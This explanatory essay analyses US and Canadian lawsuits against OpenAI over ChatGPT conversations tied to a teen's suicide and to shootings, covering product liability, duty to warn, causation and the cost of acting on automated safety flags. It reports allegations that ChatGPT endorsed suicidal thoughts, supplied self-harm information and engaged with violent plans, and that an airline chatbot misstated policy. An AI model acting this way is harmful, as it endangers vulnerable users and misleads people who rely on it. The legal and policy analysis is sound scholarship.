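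On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed, except for passages about making weapons. The records released on December 8 show that the shooter moved from writing violent fantasies to discussing attacks on real places, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Unsealed court documents reveal the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT*. If she discussed those attacks before the ban in June 2025, the plaintiffs can more easily argue that OpenAI should have made a referral. If she did so only on the second account, they will need to show that OpenAI should have noticed she was back.

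### Other cases against the company

In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or provided information about self-harm. More families have sued since, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to the broadcaster KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

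Some cases are in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit brought after a man killed his mother and then himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling addressed overlap with the state cases and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of describing its products as safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. A state that sues over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of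 the families' cases. But the states' suits may end in penalties and court orders without compensating any of the families.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Raines claim both negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability, like the EU's new directive, requires plaintiffs to prove a defect and causation, but not carelessness. It applies only if ChatGPT is a product. The directive treats software as a product, but US courts have not settled the question.

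The families' best argument is that OpenAI, like a manufacturer, designs ChatGPT, sells it to millions of people and can test and change it. Many of the defects they allege are design choices, such as letting a conversation continue no matter how many times the system flags it.

OpenAI can respond that ChatGPT provides a service consisting of words, and that courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a publisher was not strictly liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on its guide to wild mushrooms. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because they are technical tools.

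A Florida federal judge made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death and a companion chatbot. She let the product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled before an appeals court could review her ruling. Under her approach, the Raines' complaint about a missing safeguard is stronger than a complaint about the content of one reply. The distinction will be hard to apply because a chatbot's design affects everything it writes.

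In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the widow of one victim argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If a court treated ChatGPT's replies as protected speech, plaintiffs would have more reason to focus on alerts, age checks and the decision not to call the police.

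The product question may matter less in the Tumbler Ridge cases if OpenAI succeeds in moving them to British Columbia, where a person injured by a defective product normally has to prove negligence anyway.

### Blaming the chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected an argument that a company might use to avoid these questions, namely that the AI acted on its own. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

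California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability. The law may therefore make little difference to OpenAI, which has reportedly argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death and, in the Florida case, that the company had no duty to warn. Courts may also have to decide whether the law applies to events before 2026.

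*Moffatt* was an easier case than either of the main suits against OpenAI. The airline gave a customer wrong information, he relied on it, and his loss was simple to calculate. No third party committed a crime, and the tribunal did not need to consider what anyone would have done with a warning. An output monitor could have caught the mistake by comparing the chatbot's answer with the fare policy on the airline's website. The decision shows that a deployer can be liable for a chatbot's statements, but it gives little guidance on what a company must do when a user's messages suggest danger.

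### What a flag proves about knowledge

Negligence usually depends on what a defendant knew or should have known. The cases involve different kinds of notice:

| Case | What OpenAI had | Its likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | Automated scores | No employee may have seen them |
| Tumbler Ridge | A staff review that ended in a ban | The account did not show an imminent threat |
| Jane Doe, an alleged stalking victim | A warning from the person at risk | It suspended the account when it learned of the situation |

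An automated score is the weakest of these as evidence of knowledge. A score of 90% can't be read as a 90% chance of being right unless someone has checked the classifier against real cases. Even an accurate score is weak evidence if no person or other program used it. But "should have known" is a lower standard than "knew", and a company that builds a system to identify users at risk will struggle to argue that it had no reason to look at the results.

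Repeated flags are also stronger evidence than a single flag. If flags above 90% were wrong half the time and their errors were independent, the chance that all 23 of the highest flags were wrong would be about one in eight million. The errors are not independent, because a teenager writing a novel about suicide could set off every one of those flags. But a person who read the conversations could probably distinguish fiction from a real risk in a few minutes. The strongest version of the family's argument is therefore that 23 high scores from one account should have led somebody to read the conversations, whether or not any one message justified an intervention.

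In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI cannot easily deny that it knew about the conversations, since it banned the account over them. The dispute is about how much danger they showed. In the Florida case, the company says it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make if its own reviewers had recommended calling the police.

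The alleged stalking victim sued in April 2026. Her claims in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) include negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a thing to a person they know, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously, such as a car to a drunk driver. OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account on April 8, when it was first informed, but her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the chat logs.

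### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

US law generally does not require people to protect someone from another person's crime, even if they know about the danger, unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the offender. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they know, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger.

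The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI was in a better position than many therapists. It had a written record of the conversations and a team to review them, and it had already decided that some threats justified calling the police. OpenAI can answer that it doesn't treat its users, has never met them and cannot diagnose them from text. California now limits even therapists' liability to cases where a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A conversation about attacking a particular school might meet that test, but a violent fantasy with no real target probably would not.

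An older suicide case favours OpenAI against the Raines. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. The court was reluctant to impose such a duty on people who were not therapists and had no control over him. OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose chatbot is even less like a therapist than a pastor is.

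The Raines have a way to avoid this problem, because much of their case is about what ChatGPT did rather than what OpenAI failed to do. A company that supplies something harmful has an ordinary duty of care, even without a special relationship. For the same reason, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may do better to emphasise the chatbot's replies than OpenAI's failure to call the police. Corley called ChatGPT's responses to a self-described minor with mental health problems "a central issue" in those cases.

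### Proving that it caused the harm

Under California law, OpenAI can be liable for Adam's death without being its only cause, because the usual test is whether its conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't defeat the claim by themselves, and may support the argument that he needed more protection. But courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve a negligent party of liability. To overcome this, the family would have to show that his death was a foreseeable result of ChatGPT's responses.

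A court may also ask what would have happened if OpenAI had acted on the flags. Ending the conversation might have prompted Adam to talk to a person, or it might have left him feeling rejected and sent him to another website. One can reasonably argue that a chatbot should keep listening to someone in distress, but not that it should give them information about suicide methods. The family's claim is therefore easier to defend if it concerns specific replies rather than the decision to keep talking. An alert to his parents might have helped most. After the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can send such alerts.

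Causation requires proving more steps in the Tumbler Ridge case. British Columbia alleges that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", but a civil plaintiff normally has to show that it probably would have. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would have investigated, a 70% chance that they would then have found grounds to intervene, and an 80% chance that this would have stopped the attack. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is about 45%. The real probabilities are unknown, and evidence from the police could raise or lower any of them.

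The RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already visited the family's home because of mental health concerns and had once removed guns, which they later returned. OpenAI could argue that one more report would have changed nothing, while the plaintiffs could argue that officers who knew this history would have taken a warning about planned violence more seriously.

### The privacy cost of acting on flags

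OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might tell the police about imminent threats to other people, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm to them, out of respect for users' privacy. Not reporting self-harm was defensible, because a visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people might stop describing suicidal thoughts if they expected a chatbot to report them. But the company could have had trained staff read the conversations, or contacted a parent when the user was a child, without involving the police.

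The number of users makes even this difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing each person's conversations for five minutes would take 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time staff. A review limited to children, or to accounts with many high scores, would take far less time.

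Threats to others are rarer, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose that 10 of 100 million users are planning an attack, and a monitor flags nine of them along with 0.01% of everyone else. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and sending every name to the police would be indefensible. If reviewers then read the conversations, kept all nine real cases and wrongly kept 1% of the others, the police would receive 109 names, and about one in twelve would belong to someone planning an attack. Many people would accept that rate for mass shootings, although the other 100 people would have done nothing wrong. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why a recommendation from human reviewers deserves much more weight than an automated flag.

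Reviewing conversations also reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege OpenAI misled them by letting outside companies read conversations without consent. Several of the state suits also object to how much data the company collects, particularly from children. OpenAI could therefore face claims for reading too many conversations as well as for failing to act on the ones it read.

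Some people worry that if companies can be held liable for ignoring flags, they will stop looking for danger. This concern has a precedent. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. An earlier decision had protected CompuServe, a rival that did not review what it carried. Congress changed the law the following year so that services would not be punished for trying to remove harmful material.

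The same incentive does not fully apply here, because a company can be liable without a flag. The Raines' claim that ChatGPT was badly designed does not depend on the flags, and a chatbot with no monitoring would be easier to attack as defective. But written policies and staff reviews still create evidence that plaintiffs can use, so a cautious company might monitor less closely or keep fewer records.

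Lawmakers could reduce that temptation by requiring some monitoring and protecting companies that respond reasonably. California has done part of this. Since January 2026, it has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, although OpenAI may dispute whether ChatGPT is covered. The state goes further for therapists, protecting them from liability if they make reasonable efforts to warn the victim and the police. A similar rule for chatbots would need to specify who must review a flag and how serious a threat has to be. It would also need to penalize careless reports, because a company that can't be sued for calling the police has little reason to protect the users it wrongly suspects.
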